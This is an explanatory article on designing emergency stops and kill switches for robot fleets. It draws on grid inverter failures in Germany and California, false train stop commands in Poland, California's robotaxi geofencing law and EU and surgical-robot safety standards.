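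A drone with several propellers falls if its motors lose power. From 100 m, it would hit the ground after about 4.5 seconds at 160 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Landing nearby or flying home is usually safer than cutting the power. Hovering works only while the battery lasts and the wind is light enough, as the Melbourne pilot found. Cutting the power can still be right if a drone is over open water and heading for a crowd.

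A surgical robot may be holding a blood vessel closed when it has to stop. If its gripper goes limp, the bleeding starts again, but if the arm locks rigidly, the patient's breathing can pull the tissue against it. One sensible design would cut power to the blade at once (a category 0 stop), keep the arm powered so that it maintains a gentle grip (category 2), and let the surgeon open the gripper by hand. In one of the rabbit operations, a safety limit halted the robot, but the stop did no harm because a surgeon was there to take over.

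Warehouse robots are the easiest of the four to stop safely. A robot can normally brake where it is and switch off, as long as its load can't topple and it isn't blocking a fire exit.

### Designing a stop for a whole fleet

Anyone standing next to a machine should be able to stop it. A command to the whole fleet can do much more harm, so an operator might require two people to agree. If each person answers within a minute 95% of the time, two named people will both answer only about 90% of the time. Allowing any two of three people on duty to give the order raises this to about 99%, as long as the same problem doesn't keep several of them from answering.

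Restarting should be harder than stopping. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart a machine but only allow someone to restart it. A fleet operator should also restart machines in stages, as with a software release, in case the fault is still there.

The machines have to check that a stop command is genuine. The operator can sign it with a secret key, and each machine can verify the signature with a public key. The public key can't create signatures, so a thief who extracts it from one machine can't use it to stop the rest. If the signed message includes the time and the machines it covers, nobody can reuse an old command or extend a command to more machines. But if the operator lets a security certificate expire, every machine in the fleet might reject a genuine stop command on the same day.

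A command also can't reach a machine that has lost its connection. A local timer can stop such a machine by letting it run only while it keeps receiving a regular signal. But a network failure can then stop the fleet, which may be what happened in Wuhan. Machines can take milder steps before stopping. For example, a taxi that loses contact might refuse new passengers after one minute, leave the motorway after five and park after 20.

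The kill switch should run in a separate program from the software it may have to stop. Otherwise, a single bad release could both cause a fault and disable the kill switch. Staff also need to test the switch regularly, because it can break without anyone noticing until an emergency. The average chance that it is broken is roughly λτ/2, where λ is its failure rate and τ is the time between tests. If it breaks once in ten years on average, yearly tests leave about a 5% chance that it won't work when needed, and monthly tests leave about 0.4%.

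### Stopping only part of a fleet

An operator can limit a stop to one software version, place or task. In the TruDi recall, hospitals had to stop using two models of curette with one version of the software but could keep using other instruments. Waymo's stop in November 2026 applied only to freeways.

A narrow stop does less harm than stopping the whole fleet but requires some knowledge of the fault. Stopping only the devices on one version requires the same accurate records as a rollback, and it fails if the fault was introduced in an earlier version than the operator thinks. Stopping devices only in certain places or at certain times requires less understanding of the fault. For example, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours.

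### When to stop

The operator should stop the machines if the expected harm of continuing is greater than the harm of stopping:

p × H > S

- p is the probability that the fault is real.
- H is the harm that stopping would prevent if the fault is real.
- S is the harm that stopping would cause.

For example, if H is $10 million and S is $500,000, the operator should stop when p is above 5%. Waiting for proof would be a mistake, but S is not zero, so stopping for every rumour would be too.

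H includes only the harm that a stop would prevent. If a car stopped in a fast lane would be just as likely to cause a crash as one that kept driving, stopping it there prevents no harm.

S usually grows faster than the number of machines. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but many stopped taxis can block one another and the recovery trucks. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) reports that robotaxis in Northern California have also obstructed emergency vehicles.

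Suppose each car in the hypothetical fleet of 4,000 would cause an average of $10,000 in harm if a suspected fault were real and the car kept driving. Suppose also that stopping one car on the street costs $50, plus 50 cents for each other stopped car.

| Cars stopped at once | Harm of stopping per car | Stop if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | About $100 | 1% |
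| 1,000 | About $550 | 5.5% |
| 4,000 | About $2,050 | 20.5% |

If there is a 5% chance that the fault is real, the best response in this example is to stop about 450 of the 4,000 cars on the street at once. Stopping all of them would do more harm than good. After about 450 stops, stopping one more car would add about $500 of harm, including the extra delay to the others, and would be expected to prevent the same amount. The operator should stop the cars most exposed to the trigger and bring the others back to their depots in groups. If returning a car to its depot costs only $50, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 0.5%, although the car has to drive there with the suspected fault.

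The same rule helps determine how far to trust an automatic alarm. Suppose an alarm detects every real fleet-wide fault, which occurs once in two years, but also goes off falsely four times a year. One alarm in nine (about 11%) is real. That is too low to justify stopping the whole fleet on the street, but easily high enough to justify bringing it in.

A company may also get S wrong because much of the harm falls on other people, such as the drivers stuck behind its cars. California has begun to fine companies for some of this harm. Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, reports that the penalty applies when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. The fine gives companies a reason to develop better ways to move stopped cars, but it could also discourage them from ordering stops they ought to order.

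### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

A protective stop built into every machine can itself be a shared fault. Germany narrowly avoided a failure of this kind in its solar installations. Each has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and the frequency rises when power stations produce more than people use.

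Rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generating plants, including solar ones, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to Döring, an analyst at the consultancy Ecofys. These rules were reasonable when there was little solar power. By 2012 there was so much solar power that its sudden loss could have caused a blackout. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economy ministry (BMWi), compares the capacity at risk with that of 9 to 13 large power plants. If each produces about 1,000 megawatts (MW), that is 9,000 to 13,000 MW, while Europe's shared reserve could replace only 3,000 MW.

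Suppose the grid has 1,000 MW too much power and the solar plants are producing 10,000 MW. If they all switch off at 50.2 Hz, the surplus becomes a shortage of 9,000 MW, three times the reserve. If their cutoffs are instead spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 Hz, 1,000 MW has switched off by the time the frequency reaches 50.3 Hz. That removes the surplus, so the other plants can stay on.

The actual remedy was similar. An ordinance that took effect in July 2012 required owners and grid companies to change the existing plants within three years. pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* explains that older plants above 10 kilowatts now switch off at different frequencies, while newer ones gradually reduce their output as the frequency rises. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) had estimated the cost of changing the solar plants at €65 million to €175 million.

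The retrofit of about 90,000 plants of 30 to 100 kilowatts was due to be finished by May 2014, but coordinating so many grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers delayed it, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The setting had become expensive to change because hundreds of thousands of machines had it.

Each inverter did exactly what the rules required, so any one of them would have passed a test on its own without revealing the danger. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by DNV, a company that tests power equipment, therefore recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

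Robot fleets can apply the German remedy to their local timers by randomizing how long each device waits before stopping. If 1,000 cars park after 10 minutes without contact, a 15-minute network failure stops all of them. If each car instead has a random limit between 10 and 40 minutes, the same failure stops only about 167. However, some cars will then drive for up to 40 minutes when nobody can reach them.

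### The Blue Cut fire

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused faults on high-voltage power lines, and solar plants in the region suddenly stopped supplying power. pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022) reports a temporary loss of 1,178 MW.

Many of the Californian inverters reacted to a frequency change that had not happened, whereas the German ones would have reacted to a real one. According to the National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*, the main cause was that some inverters miscalculated the frequency as below 57 Hz, the level at which they disconnect. The actual frequency was still close to the US grid's normal 60 Hz.

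The inverters made this mistake because they measured the frequency almost instantaneously. At 60 Hz, a cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds, and at 57 Hz it takes 17.5. If a fault on a power line distorts the wave and makes one cycle seem 0.9 milliseconds too long, an inverter that measures only that cycle will calculate a frequency below 57 Hz. An inverter that averages ten cycles will get about 59.7 Hz and stay connected.

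Buying inverters from different manufacturers did not prevent the loss. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), a presentation by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, covers 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers. Some of the inverters had the frequency fault, but others disconnected because of low voltage, high voltage or too much current.

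The remedy for the frequency fault was to make inverters wait and measure for longer before disconnecting. According to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, NERC also sent an alert asking owners to check whether their inverters could react to wrong frequency calculations or abnormal voltages.

Solar plants have continued to drop out together. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four such events in 2024. In the largest, on March 25, the grid lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power from 28 units. In all four, the grid's own protection had cleared the original fault normally. These events show that fixing one false trigger leaves others, but they don't show that the frequency remedy failed, because their causes may differ from those of 2016.

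The German and Californian problems both came from ordinary settings and measurement software, not from learned models. A learned monitor that can stop every robot in a fleet could cause the same kind of failure, and engineers would probably find its triggers harder to predict.

### The false stop commands in Poland

In August 2023, unauthorised radio signals triggered emergency stops on about 20 trains in north-western Poland. Nobody was hurt, and the trains were running again within hours. The railway's older radio system did not check who had sent a stop command.

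The system was open because railway workers who see an obstruction need to stop nearby trains within seconds, and a security check that wrongly rejects a genuine warning could lead to deaths. This openness made real commands very likely to work, but it also let false ones work.

This trade-off suits trains better than most robots. Signals normally protect a stopped train from the train behind, while a car stopped in a motorway lane has only its lights and the attention of other drivers to protect it. A false command that cut power to the motors of a drone fleet would be more dangerous still.

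Authentication is the obvious defence against unauthorised stop commands, but limiting what each command can do also helps. If a roadside official's command can stop only cars within 500 m, someone who steals the code can't use it to stop a city's whole fleet. Operators should also log every stop and investigate false ones quickly, because staff who have dealt with several false stops may start to ignore real ones.

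### California's geofencing law

A California law that took effect on July 1, 2026 lets dispatchers, police officers and other first responders order driverless cars out of an area. The statute, as reproduced on FindLaw, calls such an order an "emergency geofencing message" and defines an emergency as a sudden event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services.

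The message has to include how long the cars should stay away, and the official can extend that time. Companies objected that the DMV's draft definition of an avoidance area went beyond the statute, and the department agreed and changed it, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The law also requires a remote operator who can immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Including movement is wise because the car may be blocking a fire engine.

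The statute lets an official send the message by any commonly available method and does not specify how the company should verify the sender. The company has 30 business days to set up the process after an official asks to start using it, which leaves time to agree on a check. The DMV's rules separately require companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting false control commands.

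The DMV can limit a fleet's size and where and when it drives, or require a test driver on board. It can impose any of these restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard. A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department can also suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall, but only the cars the recall covers. That limit has little effect when a recall covers the whole fleet, as both of Waymo's November recalls apparently did.

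Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, argues that federal law could override some of California's vehicle design rules, such as the requirement for a two-way voice link for emergency workers. Other states are following with their own rules. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### The EU Machinery Regulation

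The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers factory and warehouse robots but not ordinary road cars, will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It will require most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times. The emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It can also trigger protective movements where necessary, so a robot could lower its load as part of the stop.

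When machines are designed to work together, the stop controls must be able to stop all related equipment if leaving it running could be dangerous. In a warehouse, this could mean stopping the whole fleet. These general rules don't cover a mobile machine's driving function, which has separate braking requirements.

Several provisions deal with lost or false signals. Losing the network must not create a hazard or prevent a machine from completing a stop. Remote-controlled machines must respond only to the intended control units and must stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time. The law therefore requires the kind of local timer described earlier.

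Where supervision is relevant, a remote supervisor must also be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must first be able to see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this applies even to stopping the machine, which would make it difficult for one person to halt hundreds of robots with a single command. The machine also can't operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so a failure of the supervision system could stop a whole fleet.

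The regulation applies stricter approval procedures to safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learned model that decides when a robot must stop could fall into this category.

### Standards for surgical robots

Surgical robots have their own international standard, IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019 and amended in 2023. It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment. That general standard requires manufacturers to identify a device's essential performance, meaning the clinical functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk, and to set limits for those functions in normal use and after a single fault.

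If a robot is holding an artery closed, its grip could be part of its essential performance. Cutting the power would then not count as safe just because the robot stopped moving. The manufacturer would have to show that the grip holds without power, or that the surgeon can take over in time.

These standards concern the safety of each robot and its patient. If a manufacturer told hospitals to stop using a software version that ran on all of a hospital's robots, the hospital would need a way to finish operations already under way, and enough conventional instruments and trained staff to perform surgery without the robots.
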